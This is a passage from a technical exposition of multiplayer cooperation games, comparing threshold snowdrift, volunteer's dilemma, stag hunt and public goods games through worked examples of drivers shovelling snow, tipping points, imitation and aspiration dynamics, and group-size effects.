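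If 5% of the population cooperates by shovelling, cooperators get an average payoff of −0.11 and defectors get 0.01, so cooperation dies out. At 20%, cooperators average 0.31 and defectors 0.18, so cooperation spreads. At 70%, cooperators average 0.82 and defectors 0.92, so cooperation declines. The tipping point lies between 5% and 20%, and a population that starts anywhere above it settles at 55% cooperators.

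The provision probability there is 1 − 0.452^5 − 5 × 0.548 × 0.452^4 ≈ 0.87, compared with 0.68 when one shoveller was enough. So the drivers get home more often even though the task is harder, and their average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.76.

This is because the threshold changes when a driver is pivotal. If one shoveller is enough, his choice matters only when all the others hold back, which becomes unlikely once cooperation is common. At x = 0.4 the probability is 13%. If two must shovel, his choice matters when exactly one of the others does, which has a probability of 35% at x = 0.4. His expected share of the cost is then about 0.24, so shovelling is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile at x = 0.55, where the chance of being pivotal and the expected cost have both fallen to 0.20.

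These results hold only if the population starts with enough cooperators. In the game without a threshold, a single cooperator could invade a population of defectors, and the coexistence point attracted every mixed population. With m = 2, a population that starts with 8% shovellers ends with none, and then no group clears the road. The threshold raises the success rate from 0.68 to 0.87 if the population starts with enough shovellers, and cuts it to 0 if it starts with too few. In a finite population, chance can also carry the number of shovellers across the tipping point.

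Players who meet only once face a similar uncertainty because they have three equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy: never shovel, shovel with probability 0.10, or shovel with probability 0.55. The average payoffs are 0, about 0.05 and 0.76. All five players would prefer the last equilibrium, but the payoffs don't ensure that they expect one another to choose it.

### Raising the threshold

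Souza and colleagues computed the rest points for groups of 20 and found that raising m moves both to the right. Sui and colleagues find the same. The five drivers show it too, with b = 1 and c = 0.6:

| Threshold m | Critical c/b | Tipping point | Coexistence point | Provision there | Average payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
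| 3 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 1 (everyone cooperates) | 1 | 0.88 |

Each increase in the threshold makes success more likely once cooperation is established, but makes cooperation harder to establish. Something similar happens in collective-risk games, a related family of models in which a group that misses its target risks a loss. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) reports that a higher threshold in these games increases the stable share of cooperators and slightly increases the success rate, but fewer starting populations reach that state.

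The last row of the table is a different kind of game. If all n members must cooperate, nobody can leave without ruining the task, so universal cooperation is stable and there is no coexistence point. With a loss of c/n for a failed effort, cooperators pay c/n whatever happens, and they break even when bx^(n−1) = c/n. The tipping point is therefore

x = (c/(nb))^(1/(n−1)).

For n = m = 2 this is c/(2b), the tipping point of the two-player case described earlier, which is 0.3 in the running example. Game theorists call that case a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each is tempted to hunt a hare alone. Peña shows that every game with m = n and c < nb has this pattern of stable states at both extremes and one tipping point between them.

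The critical c/b is below 1 for m = 2 and above 1 for the higher thresholds. Souza and colleagues found the same pattern in larger groups. When m is a small fraction of n, cooperation requires a cost below b, but when m is large enough, it can persist at a cost above b. It does so in the earlier example with c = 1.2 and three shovellers required. There, a well-mixed population has a tipping point at 0.46 and a coexistence point at 0.60, where about 69% of groups succeed. If only one or two shovellers were required, cooperation would die out at the same cost.

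Even so, for thresholds between 1 and n, the critical value of c/b stays well below m, the limit when players can assign roles. Random groups often have too few cooperators, whose work is wasted, or more than they need, so that no single cooperator makes a difference. For m = 2, the critical value is 0.95 rather than 2. The two limits agree only when m is 1 or n.

Large groups are less likely to provide the benefit when two cooperators are needed, as they were when one was enough. If the threshold stays at 2 while the group becomes very large, the number of cooperators per group again follows a Poisson distribution. At c/b = 0.6, the coexistence point then corresponds to an average of 2.6 cooperators per group, compared with 2.7 in a group of five, but the provision probability falls from 0.87 to 0.74. This is still higher than the 0.61 that very large groups reach when one cooperator is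 enough. The critical c/b also falls, from 0.95 to 0.84.

### What a failed effort costs

The tipping point depends heavily on what cooperators lose when too few turn up, which papers define differently. Many later papers kept the loss of c/m, including *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024). *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, 2021) instead splits the full cost among the k cooperators in a failed effort, so each loses c/k. With c = 0.6 and m = 2, a lone shoveller then loses 0.6 instead of 0.3.

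Frieswijk and colleagues' rule simplifies the algebra. Every group with at least one cooperator spends exactly c, so the expected cost per cooperator is c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx), as in the game without a threshold. The rule is harder to match to the examples, because a lone church builder would bear the full cost of a church without completing one. The c/m rule fits jobs in which each person can do only a limited amount of work. Splitting the full cost fits better when the group commits to a fixed expense, such as hiring a machine, before it knows whether enough people will come.

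Souza and colleagues remark that switching to c/k changes nothing qualitatively, and Peña's proof confirms this, since it covers both rules. The numbers do change. For the five drivers with m = 2 and c/b = 0.6:

| Loss to each cooperator if the task fails | Tipping point | Coexistence point | Provision there | Critical c/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c/m (Souza and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
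| c/k (Frieswijk and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| nothing | none | 0.56 | 0.88 | 2 |

Switching from c/m to c/k roughly doubles the tipping point because cooperators near it are usually alone. Working alone costs twice as much under c/k, so a cooperator needs about twice the chance of meeting a partner to break even. Lone cooperators are uncommon at the coexistence point, so the rule hardly matters there. Its effect on the critical ratio matters more in practice. At c = 0.8, cooperation can persist if a failed effort costs c/m, but it always dies out if the cost is c/k. Two papers on the "threshold snowdrift game" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether cooperation is possible and both be correct.

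A higher threshold produces more cooperators mainly because it changes when a player is pivotal, meaning that their cooperation decides whether the group reaches the threshold. Souza and colleagues suggest instead that cooperation rises because the cost to each individual falls as m rises. But under the c/k rule, the expected cost at any given x is the same for every m, and the coexistence point still jumps from 0.21 to 0.53 when m goes from 1 to 2, so falling costs explain little of the rise.

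The last row of the table describes a rule studied by the economists Höffler and Herold, in which cooperators pay only if the task succeeds. A lone shoveller then loses nothing, the gains from switching change sign only once, and Peña shows that a single stable mixture remains, so the tipping point disappears. Universal defection is still a Nash equilibrium, since a lone cooperator gains nothing by working, but a population leaves it as soon as a few cooperators appear. Their numbers grow slowly at first because most of them have no partner and merely break even. A group that can refund contributions to a failed project can thus get cooperation started with very few cooperators, although this only works for costs that can be returned, such as money, and not for time spent shovelling.

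Sui and colleagues consider groups with more cooperators than the task can use. They argue that each cooperator's share of the cost cannot keep shrinking as more join, so they add an upper threshold beyond which further cooperators no longer reduce it. Raising this upper threshold always favours cooperation. In the extreme case, where it equals m, each cooperator's cost is c/m however many cooperate, and f_C − f_D is b times the probability of being pivotal, minus c/m. This difference peaks at x = (m − 1)/(n − 1), where a player is most likely to be pivotal.

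With two of five drivers required, that peak is at 0.25. If extra helpers don't reduce each driver's share of the work, the tipping point stays at 0.10, but the coexistence point drops from 0.55 to 0.45 and the provision probability from 0.87 to 0.74. Sharing the work among extra helpers therefore raises the level at which cooperation settles, but does almost nothing to get cooperation started, because extra helpers are rare when few drivers cooperate.

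## Why the outcome differs from the public goods game

With r = 3, five players in the public goods game end up contributing nothing. In the snowdrift game, the same five settle at 21% cooperators, or at either 55% or none if two must shovel. The outcomes differ because, in the snowdrift game but not the public goods game, a player's gain from switching strategies depends on how many others cooperate.

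The table gives a player's gain from cooperating when 0 to 4 of the other four players cooperate, with b = 1 and c = 0.6. Each contributor pays the full c in the public goods game, while the cooperators split it in the snowdrift games.

| Other cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (r = 3) | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Snowdrift, m = 1 | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
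| Snowdrift, m = 2 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

In the public goods game, the gain from cooperating is rc/n − c however many others cooperate, so defection is always better. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is better only for the player who brings the number of shovellers up to the threshold m, which is the first shoveller if m = 1 and the second if m = 2.

Group size also affects the two games differently. Players in the public goods game divide the pot, so a contributor's return on their own contribution, rc/n, shrinks as the group grows. One person's use of a cleared road leaves no less for the others, so a lone shoveller nets b − c in a group of any size. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, sorted such problems partly by this distinction. He classed his example, neighbours whose road needs clearing of snow in winter, as a game of chicken,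 not a prisoner's dilemma.

### Counting sign changes

A little algebra shows why the number of sign changes in a row limits the number of mixed rest points. Write d_j for the gain when j others cooperate. In a well-mixed population,

f_C − f_D = the sum over j from 0 to n − 1 of C(n−1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(n−1−j) d_j.

Dividing this by (1 − x)^(n−1) and setting z = x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector, gives a polynomial in z. Its coefficients, C(n−1, j)d_j, have the same signs as the gains. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots of a polynomial equals the number of sign changes among its coefficients, or is smaller by an even number. Peña uses this rule to derive the bound on rest points.

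For the five drivers with m = 2 the polynomial is

−0.30 + 2.80z − 1.20z² − 0.60z³ − 0.12z⁴.

The polynomial's coefficients change sign twice, so it has either two positive roots or none. It has two, z ≈ 0.11 and z ≈ 1.21, which correspond to the tipping point at x = 0.10 and the coexistence point at x = 0.55. With m = 1, the signs change once, so there is exactly one positive root. In the public goods game, the signs never change, so there is no positive root.

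When cooperators are very rare, almost every player has no cooperating companions, so defectors resist invasion if the first gain in the row is negative. When nearly everyone cooperates, almost every player has only cooperating companions, so defectors can invade if the last gain is negative.

The sizes of the gains from cooperating matter too, especially if players choose with a lot of randomness. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways players may revise their choices when payoffs have only a weak influence. They may imitate others who earn more, or switch when their own payoff falls short of what they hope for. Under imitation, cooperation is on average the more common strategy in a large population if the sum of the gains is positive. Under the second rule, the sum weights each gain by C(n−1, j), where j is the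 number of other players who cooperate, so the gains at intermediate values of j count more.

The two tests give different results for the five drivers with m = 2. The plain sum is −0.07, so defection is more common under imitation, while the weighted sum is +0.58, so cooperation is more common under the other rule. They differ because the plain sum is proportional to the average of f_C − f_D over all values of x, while the weighted sum is proportional to its value at x = 0.5, where cooperators do slightly better. Both sums are negative for the public goods game and for the snowdrift game with m = 1.

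### The step in the benefit and the shared cost

Unlike the public goods game, the snowdrift game provides its full benefit once enough players cooperate, and its cooperators share the cost. Only the first difference leads cooperators and defectors to coexist.

In the volunteer's dilemma, a single cooperator still produces the full benefit, but cooperators don't share the cost. Cooperating changes a player's payoff by +0.40 if no one else cooperates and by −0.60 if someone else does. These changes have the same signs as in the snowdrift game, and there is again one stable mixture, with 12% cooperators instead of 21%.

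If the cooperators share the cost but each one adds 0.2 to every member's benefit, the gains become −0.40, −0.10, 0, +0.05 and +0.08. They change from negative to positive, so the mixed rest point, at about 59% cooperators, is a tipping point. Sharing lowers the cost to each new cooperator, and this alone leads to either full cooperation or none. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, prove the corresponding result for benefits that accelerate, as long as the cost to each contributor doesn't rise with the number of contributors.

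Cost sharing can raise the proportion of cooperators in a population where they coexist with defectors, but the two coexist because a player gains no further benefit from cooperating once enough others have done so.

### Public goods games with a threshold

A threshold can do the same for a public goods game. In the simplest version each contributor pays c, contributors get no refund, and everybody receives b if at least m contribute. Cooperators then do better than defectors when

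b × C(n−1, m−1) x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−m) > c,

that is, when the chance of being pivotal exceeds c/b. For m between 1 and n the gains run minus, plus, minus, as in the threshold snowdrift game, so there are two mixed rest points or none.

In the five-player threshold public goods game, the chance that one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold is at most about 0.42 for m = 2 or 4, and 0.375 for m = 3, so cooperation dies out in all three cases at c = 0.6. In the threshold snowdrift game, the payoff differences between cooperating and defecting have the same signs, but cooperation survives at c = 0.6 because the cooperators split that cost. With two cooperators, each bears a cost of 0.3, compared with 0.6 in the public goods game.

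*Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) keeps the public goods game's pot, which grows with each contribution, but adds a minimum number of contributors. Its example is a pride of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two rush the prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. Hunting this way takes at least three lionesses, and four do even better.

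If at least m players contribute, the payoffs are those of the ordinary public goods game. If fewer do, contributors lose c and nobody receives anything. Switching from defecting to contributing changes a player's payoff by −c if fewer than m − 1 others contribute, rmc/n − c if exactly m − 1 do, and rc/n − c if more do. The mth contribution raises everyone's payoff by a share of the whole pot, including what the others have put in.

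For r below n the signs are again minus, plus, minus (provided that rm exceeds n). Pacheco and colleagues show that the payoff difference peaks at x = m/n, which gives the smallest r at which cooperation can survive:

| Threshold m (n = 5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest r for cooperation | 5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1 |

The first column is the ordinary public goods game, because one contributor always meets a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold removes the benefit from groups with too few contributors, but it lets cooperation survive at a lower r. With r = 3, the ordinary game ends in universal defection, but if four of the five players must contribute, there is a tipping point at x ≈ 0.64 and a coexistence point at x ≈ 0.93.

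"Three in a boat, two must row" is the smallest such game with both a tipping point and a coexistence point, and it can be solved by hand. With n = 3 and m = 2, the rest points satisfy 4x − 3x² = 3/r. There are none for r below 2.25. At r = 2.5, the tipping point is 0.46 and the coexistence point is 0.88. Once r exceeds n, rowing pays even when both others row, so the gain from rowing changes sign only once and only a tipping point remains.

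Different papers give the same game different names. The threshold public goods game in Frieswijk and colleagues has the same payoffs as the stag hunt in Pacheco and colleagues. Peña and Nöldeke call the version with a fixed benefit a "teamwork dilemma", while Broom and colleagues call it a "threshold volunteer's dilemma".

### Public goods games that also produce coexistence

One can object that the contrast drawn so far is between the snowdrift game and the *linear* public goods game, and that linearity is a special assumption. Hauert and colleagues dropped it in their model of synergy and discounting. Suppose that the first contributor gives every member b, that each further contributor adds w times as much as the one before, and that all contributors pay the full c. The gain from switching with j other contributors is bw^j − c, and averaging over random groups gives

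f_C − f_D = b(1 − x + wx)^(n−1) − c.

If w is below 1, contributions have diminishing returns, and the mixed rest point is

x = [1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))]/(1 − w),

provided that this is below 1. For five players with b = 1 and c = 0.6 this comes to 0.12/(1 − w):

| w | Gains with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 other contributors | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (volunteer's dilemma) | +0.40, −0.60, −0.60, −0.60, −0.60 | 12% cooperate |
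| 0.5 | +0.40, −0.10, −0.35, −0.48, −0.54 | 24% cooperate |
| 0.8 | +0.40, +0.20, +0.04, −0.09, −0.19 | 60% cooperate |
| 0.9 | +0.40, +0.30, +0.21, +0.13, +0.06 | everyone cooperates |

The volunteer's dilemma and the linear public goods game (w = 1) belong to one family, and most of the games between them have a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors when b exceeds c. The objection is therefore correct that coexistence isn't unique to the snowdrift game.

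Diminishing returns produce coexistence only if a lone contributor comes out ahead, which is the defining condition of the snowdrift game. In this family of games, b stands for rc/n, the first contributor's own return, and the usual public goods assumption that r is below n makes b smaller than c. A lone contributor therefore loses, and diminishing returns make the gains from later contributions even worse. If w is greater than 1, so that contributions reinforce one another, a public goods game with r below n can have a tipping point, which lies at x ≈ 0.68 when r = 3 and w = 1.2.

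In their 2011 work on coexistence in public goods games, Archetti and Scheuring avoid the limit with an S-shaped benefit, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Peña plots an example with nine players, in which the benefit rises most steeply around the fourth contributor. There, a player gains by contributing if between one and six of the other eight do so, and loses otherwise. As the number of other contributors rises, the net gain from contributing goes from negative to positive to negative, as with a sharp threshold, so coexistence is possible although a lone contributor loses.

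The shape of the benefit also matters when players choose how much to give. In *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, Deng and Chu (2011) find that giving nothing is stable if benefits are linear. With a threshold, giving exactly the threshold amount is stable only until players who give nothing appear. With an S-shaped benefit, a contribution of more than half can be robustly stable.

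The signs of the gains put all these games into four groups:

| Signs of the gains | Stable outcomes | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Always minus | Nobody cooperates | Linear public goods game with r < n |
| Plus, then minus | Coexistence | Snowdrift game with m = 1; volunteer's dilemma; diminishing returns with b > c |
| Minus, then plus | Nobody or everybody | Any threshold game with m = n and a low enough cost; stag hunt with r > n; reinforcing contributions |
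| Minus, plus, minus | Nobody, or also coexistence if the cost is low enough | Snowdrift and public goods games with 1 < m < n; stag hunt with r < n; many S-shaped benefits |

### What an extra cooperator does for the group

The games also differ in how much one player's cooperation benefits the others. The next table gives the change in the total payoff of all five players when one of them switches to cooperating.

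| Others already cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (r = 3) | +1.20 | +1.20 | +1.20 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Snowdrift, m = 1 | +4.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snowdrift, m = 2 | −0.30 | +4.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +4.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

In the public goods game, each contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.24 and raises the other four players' payoffs by 0.36 each, so the group's total payoff rises by 1.20. With k contributors the total is (r − 1)kc, which reaches its maximum of 6 when all five contribute.

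In the snowdrift game, the group's total payoff is nb − c = 4.4 for any number of cooperators from m upwards. When a second shoveller joins the first, the newcomer takes on 0.30 of the cost and the first shoveller saves 0.30. Each later arrival likewise takes on exactly as much as the others save, so additional cooperators make the outcome fairer but don't raise the total. In the volunteer's dilemma, a newcomer doesn't reduce anyone else's cost, so each additional volunteer lowers the total by 0.60.

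The only equilibrium of the public goods game produces nothing out of a possible 6. In the snowdrift game with m = 1, one person shoveling produces the full 4.4, but groups of strangers average only about 3.0 because in some of them nobody shovels. Agreeing on roles solves that problem, but it can't help in the public goods game, where anyone assigned to contribute would rather not.

### Is more cooperation better?

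Many papers measure success by the fraction of cooperators, x. This causes no problem in the linear public goods game, where the average payoff is (r − 1)cx and so rises in proportion to x. In the snowdrift game with m = 1, the average payoff is proportional to the provision probability, which levels off as x rises. For the five drivers, raising x from 0.21 to 0.5 increases the average payoff from 0.60 to 0.85, but raising x from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.03.

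Peña and Nöldeke prove that universal cooperation gives the highest average payoff whenever an extra cooperator never lowers the group's total and sometimes raises it. The snowdrift game with m = 1 meets this condition. The game with a higher threshold doesn't, because a lone shoveller lowers the total by 0.30. They also prove that universal cooperation is optimal if no number of cooperators gives a higher total than n, and this covers the higher thresholds. Universal cooperation is therefore optimal in both versions, but its average payoff is only slightly higher than that of frequent cooperation.

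Full cooperation is a bad outcome in the volunteer's dilemma. The average payoff is b[1 − (1 − x)^n] − cx, which peaks at 0.68 for the five players when 41% volunteer. If everyone volunteers, each gets 0.40, the same as at the equilibrium.

Comparing groups of different sizes by x alone can be misleading. Zheng and colleagues concluded from the fall in x that the extent of cooperation drops in larger groups. That is correct, but the provision probability falls far less than x. For a job that one person can do, the provision probability and the average payoff are better measures of success, and x mostly shows how widely the work is spread.

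Players at a mixed equilibrium still cooperate too little, in the sense that the average payoff would rise if everyone cooperated slightly more often. A player's own gain from doing so is zero, but the other members gain. Peña and Nöldeke prove that equilibrium cooperation is below the optimum in every multiplayer prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift game as they define them. Too much cooperation is possible in some stag hunts, where an extra cooperator harms some of the others.

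### How recent classifications divide the games

Broom and colleagues call a game a social dilemma only if defectors always do better than the cooperators in their group and a cooperator would always gain by defecting. If these conditions hold only in some groups, they call it a relaxed social dilemma. The linear public goods game can meet the strict definition, but the snowdrift game is a relaxed one because a lone shoveller does better to keep shovelling.

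Peña and Nöldeke call a game a social dilemma if it has a stable equilibrium that doesn't maximise the average payoff. They call an action cooperative if everyone is better off when all choose it than when none do, and if switching to it never lowers the other players' combined payoff. A cooperative dilemma is a social dilemma with a cooperative action. Of the 24 ways to rank four different payoffs in a two-player game, only the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt qualify, while an earlier definition by the biologist Martin Nowak includes eight.

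Whether the snowdrift game is a social dilemma also depends on which equilibria are considered. Peña and Nöldeke consider only those in which all players use the same strategy. In 1998 the sociologist Peter Kollock defined a social dilemma as a game with at least one deficient equilibrium, meaning one that some other outcome would improve on for everybody. If players can have fixed roles and don't randomise, the snowdrift game with m = 1 has no such equilibrium, because the one who works can do better only if somebody else does worse. The game with m = 1 is therefore a dilemma only for players who can't arrange who will work. With m of 2 or more it is a dilemma even for players with fixed roles, because universal defection is then also an equilibrium.

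Peña and Nöldeke's three types of multiplayer game have the same stable outcomes as the two-player games they are named after. Nobody cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game has one stable mixture of cooperation and defection, and in a stag hunt either nobody or everybody cooperates. The threshold snowdrift game with m between 1 and n fits none of these types when its cost is below the critical value, because everyone defecting and a mixture are both stable. Above the critical value it behaves like a prisoner's dilemma, although a player who knew that exactly m − 1 others were cooperating might still gain by joining them.

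## Small populations and varying group sizes

The results so far assume an infinitely large population and groups of equal size. Real communities are finite, and the number of people who meet at a crossroads varies. Both differences affect whether cooperators or defectors do better.

### Imitation in a finite population

Suppose a population has Z members, i of whom cooperate. A player's n − 1 companions are drawn without replacement from the other Z − 1 members. This pool contains i − 1 cooperators if the player cooperates and i if the player defects. The difference is negligible in a large population but matters in a small one.

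Souza and colleagues let strategies spread by pairwise imitation. At each step, chance picks two players. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator's strategy replaces the defector's with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_C − f_D))),

and otherwise the defector's strategy replaces the cooperator's. This is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and at high β the strategy with the higher average payoff almost always wins.

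The gradient of selection is the probability that the number of cooperators rises by one at the next step, minus the probability that it falls by one:

g(i) = (i/Z) × ((Z − i)/Z) × tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2).

The gradient has the same sign as f_C − f_D, so β affects how fast the population changes but not where the gradient is zero. As Z grows, the process approaches replicator dynamics. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) derives the same equation for n-player games with groups drawn without replacement.

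Without mutation, the population eventually consists only of cooperators or only of defectors, because nobody can copy a strategy that has disappeared. The population therefore can't stay near a coexistence point forever, but selection pushes it towards that point from both sides and keeps it nearby until a run of chance events eliminates one type. Most steps in such a run go against selection, so the expected time until one type disappears grows steeply with Z and β. A tipping point still marks where selection changes direction, but chance can carry a small population across it.

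Hansen and Chalub (2024), in *Population dynamics and games of variable size*, describe how a strategy's probability of taking over depends on its starting share. With a coexistence point, this probability is about the same for almost every starting share, because the population first moves to that point. With a tipping point, the probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the starting share passes that point.

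In one example, 20 drivers meet in random groups of five, one shoveller is enough, b = 1, c = 0.6 and β = 1. Cooperators earn more than defectors only when there are one or two of them. A single cooperator's strategy has about a 1.4% chance of taking over the population, compared with 5% if payoffs did not affect imitation. A single defector's strategy has about a 15% chance of taking over a population with 19 cooperators.

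### Why helpers lose in small populations

A lone cooperator among Z − 1 defectors nets b − c when m = 1. Each defector shares a group with him with probability (n − 1)/(Z − 1) and then gets b. The cooperator is therefore ahead only if

c/b < (Z − n)/(Z − 1).

In an infinite population, a lone shoveller gains more than the average defector if c < b. With groups of five drivers and c/b = 0.6, this requires a population of more than 11. In a population of 10, a lone shoveller still gains 0.4b by shovelling, but the average defector gains more from his work than he does.

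The same effect appears at every threshold. Let P(k) be the probability that a group drawn from the finite population contains exactly k cooperators, and define S from P(k) as before. Averaging over groups gives

(ni/Z)(f_C − f_D) = b × mP(m) × (Z − i − n + m)/(Z − i) − cS.

The only new term is the fraction. A group with exactly m cooperators contains n − m defectors, so the fraction is the share of the population's defectors who are outside that group. A pivotal cooperator earns b for himself and for every defector in his group, so under imitation the benefit gives him an advantage only over defectors outside it.

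For groups of five with b = 1 and c = 0.6, the gradient is zero at these shares of cooperators:

| Population size Z | m = 1: coexistence point | m = 2: tipping point | m = 2: coexistence point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Infinite | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

In a population of 10 with m = 2, cooperators are ahead only when there are exactly three of them.

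Souza and colleagues studied a population of 50. With groups of 20, they found the same pattern as in an infinite population, with a tipping point and a coexistence point for thresholds above 1. They then fixed m = 5 and b/c = 5 and increased the group size. The formula above gives the numbers of cooperators at which selection favours cooperation:

| Group size n | Infinite population: tipping and coexistence points | Population of 50: cooperators are ahead when they number |
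|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 and 0.78 | 11 to 36 |
| 20 | 0.08 and 0.44 | 6 to 18 |
| 40 | 0.04 and 0.24 | 5 to 7 |
| 48 or more | – | never |

At n = 40, the range is so narrow that chance soon moves the population out of it. Souza and colleagues conclude that when group size approaches population size, cooperators are at a disadvantage whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio. Strictly, that holds only when the group is the whole population. With groups of 49 in a population of 50, five cooperators would still have an advantage if c/b were below about 0.10.

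When the group is the whole population, the fraction in the formula is zero. Within a group, a defector earns more than a cooperator whether or not the task succeeds. Imitation depends only on this comparison, so cooperation declines from every starting point.

Souza and colleagues call this effect spite, a term from W. D. Hamilton. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever be ready to harm itself in order to harm another more. A driver who refuses to shovel when nobody else will does this. He gives up 0.4 and deprives each of the other four of a benefit of 1, which in a population of five leaves him better off relative to them than if he had shovelled.

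Researchers disagree about whether "spite" is the right word. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that indiscriminate harm in small populations is selfish, because the actor benefits when its competitors do worse. They argue that harm is truly spiteful only if the actor directs it at individuals less related to it than average. The disagreement is about what counts as the actor's own gain, and it doesn't change the prediction that defection spreads.

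Souza and colleagues apply the result to Amish church-building, an example they take from the 1985 film *Witness*. The whole community is called on to help and uses the church, so their model predicts that cooperation fails, and they suggest that this may be why communities often enforce participation. The prediction assumes that people copy whoever is doing best within their own community. If they also compared themselves with members of other communities, some of which had no church, builders could do better than non-builders.

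### Players who do not copy others

The disadvantage in a single group comes from comparing one's payoff with other people's. Players make no such comparison under aspiration dynamics, the rule mentioned earlier by which they switch when their own payoff falls short of a target. In the model of Du and colleagues, a randomly chosen player with average payoff f switches strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(α − f))),

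where α is the payoff that everyone aims for. Even in a population of defectors, somebody eventually tries cooperating, so neither strategy disappears for good. The question is then which one is more common on average.

When payoffs have only a weak influence on switching, the answer doesn't depend on α. In the snowdrift game with m = 1, cooperation is the more common strategy if

the sum over j from 0 to n − 1 of C(n−1, j)/(j + 1) < b/c.

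The sum equals (2^n − 1)/n, by the identity that gave the expected share of the cost earlier. Under imitation in a large population, with rare mutations, the condition is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n < b/c. The smallest benefit-to-cost ratios that satisfy the two conditions are very different in larger groups:

| Group size n | Aspiration: b/c must exceed | Imitation: b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
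| 5 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 102.3 | 2.9 |

Under aspiration, players switch strategies almost at random, which keeps the population close to half cooperators. In a group of ten, someone else will then almost certainly do the job, so cooperating rarely raises a player's payoff. Under imitation with rare mutations, the population moves between all cooperators and all defectors. On the way, it spends as much time at low shares of cooperators, where cooperating does raise a player's payoff, as at any other share. With b/c = 15, one of the cases Du and colleagues plot, aspiration favours cooperation in groups of five but not in groups of ten, while imitation favours it in both.

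Neither rule is generally better for cooperation: in the earlier comparison with m = 2, aspiration favoured it and imitation did not.

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that cooperators make up at most half of the population on average if every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and if mutation is equally likely to produce either strategy. This holds when players imitate each other under the Fermi rule or under the Moran process, in which a player copies another with probability proportional to the other's payoff. A population that plays a single snowdrift game together meets the payoff condition at every threshold.

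Their numerical tests used only public goods games, with 28,000 parameter settings for each of the two imitation rules. Under these rules, cooperation never exceeded one half, even when r was larger than the number of players and every player would therefore have gained by contributing. In that range, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the settings under aspiration dynamics and also under introspection dynamics, in which a player compares the current payoff with what the other strategy would earn.

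When n identical players in one fixed group revise their strategies by introspection, the long-run probability of finding k cooperators is proportional to C(n, k)e^(βD_k), where D_k is the sum of the gains from switching to cooperation when 0, 1, …, k − 1 others cooperate. For five drivers with b = 1, c = 0.6 and β = 10, the average share of cooperators is 22% when m = 1, 43% when m = 2 and 62% when m = 3. The drivers clear the road more than 99% of the time in each case, because they spend most of their time with exactly m of them shovelling. These states are the equilibria with fixed roles, and the players reach them without any agreement. If the players imitated each other instead, the group would drift to universal defection.

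Introspection, though, requires each player to know what would happen if he alone changed his behaviour, whereas an imitator needs only to see who is doing well.

### Groups of different sizes

Broom and colleagues study an infinite population in which group size varies at random. They draw the number of companions from a negative binomial distribution, so they can change its variance while keeping its average fixed. In their snowdrift example, players have five companions on average and b/c is 1.5. They calculate a stable share of cooperators of about 15% when the variance is close to 5, 17% when it is 10 and 28% when it is 30.

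The running example responds even more strongly. Here players have four companions on average, with b = 1 and c = 0.6:

| Variance of the number of companions | Chance of having none | m = 1: coexistence point | m = 2: tipping and coexistence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always four) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 and 0.55 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.24 | 0.12 and 0.66 |
| 8 | 6% | 0.28 | 0.14 and 0.74 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.52 | none |

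When one shoveller is enough, variation in group size helps cooperators because it leaves more people in small groups or alone. A driver alone at the drift gets 0.4 by shovelling and 0 by waiting, and so has no reason to defect. If c/b were below about 0.50, cooperators would take over completely at the highest variance in the table.

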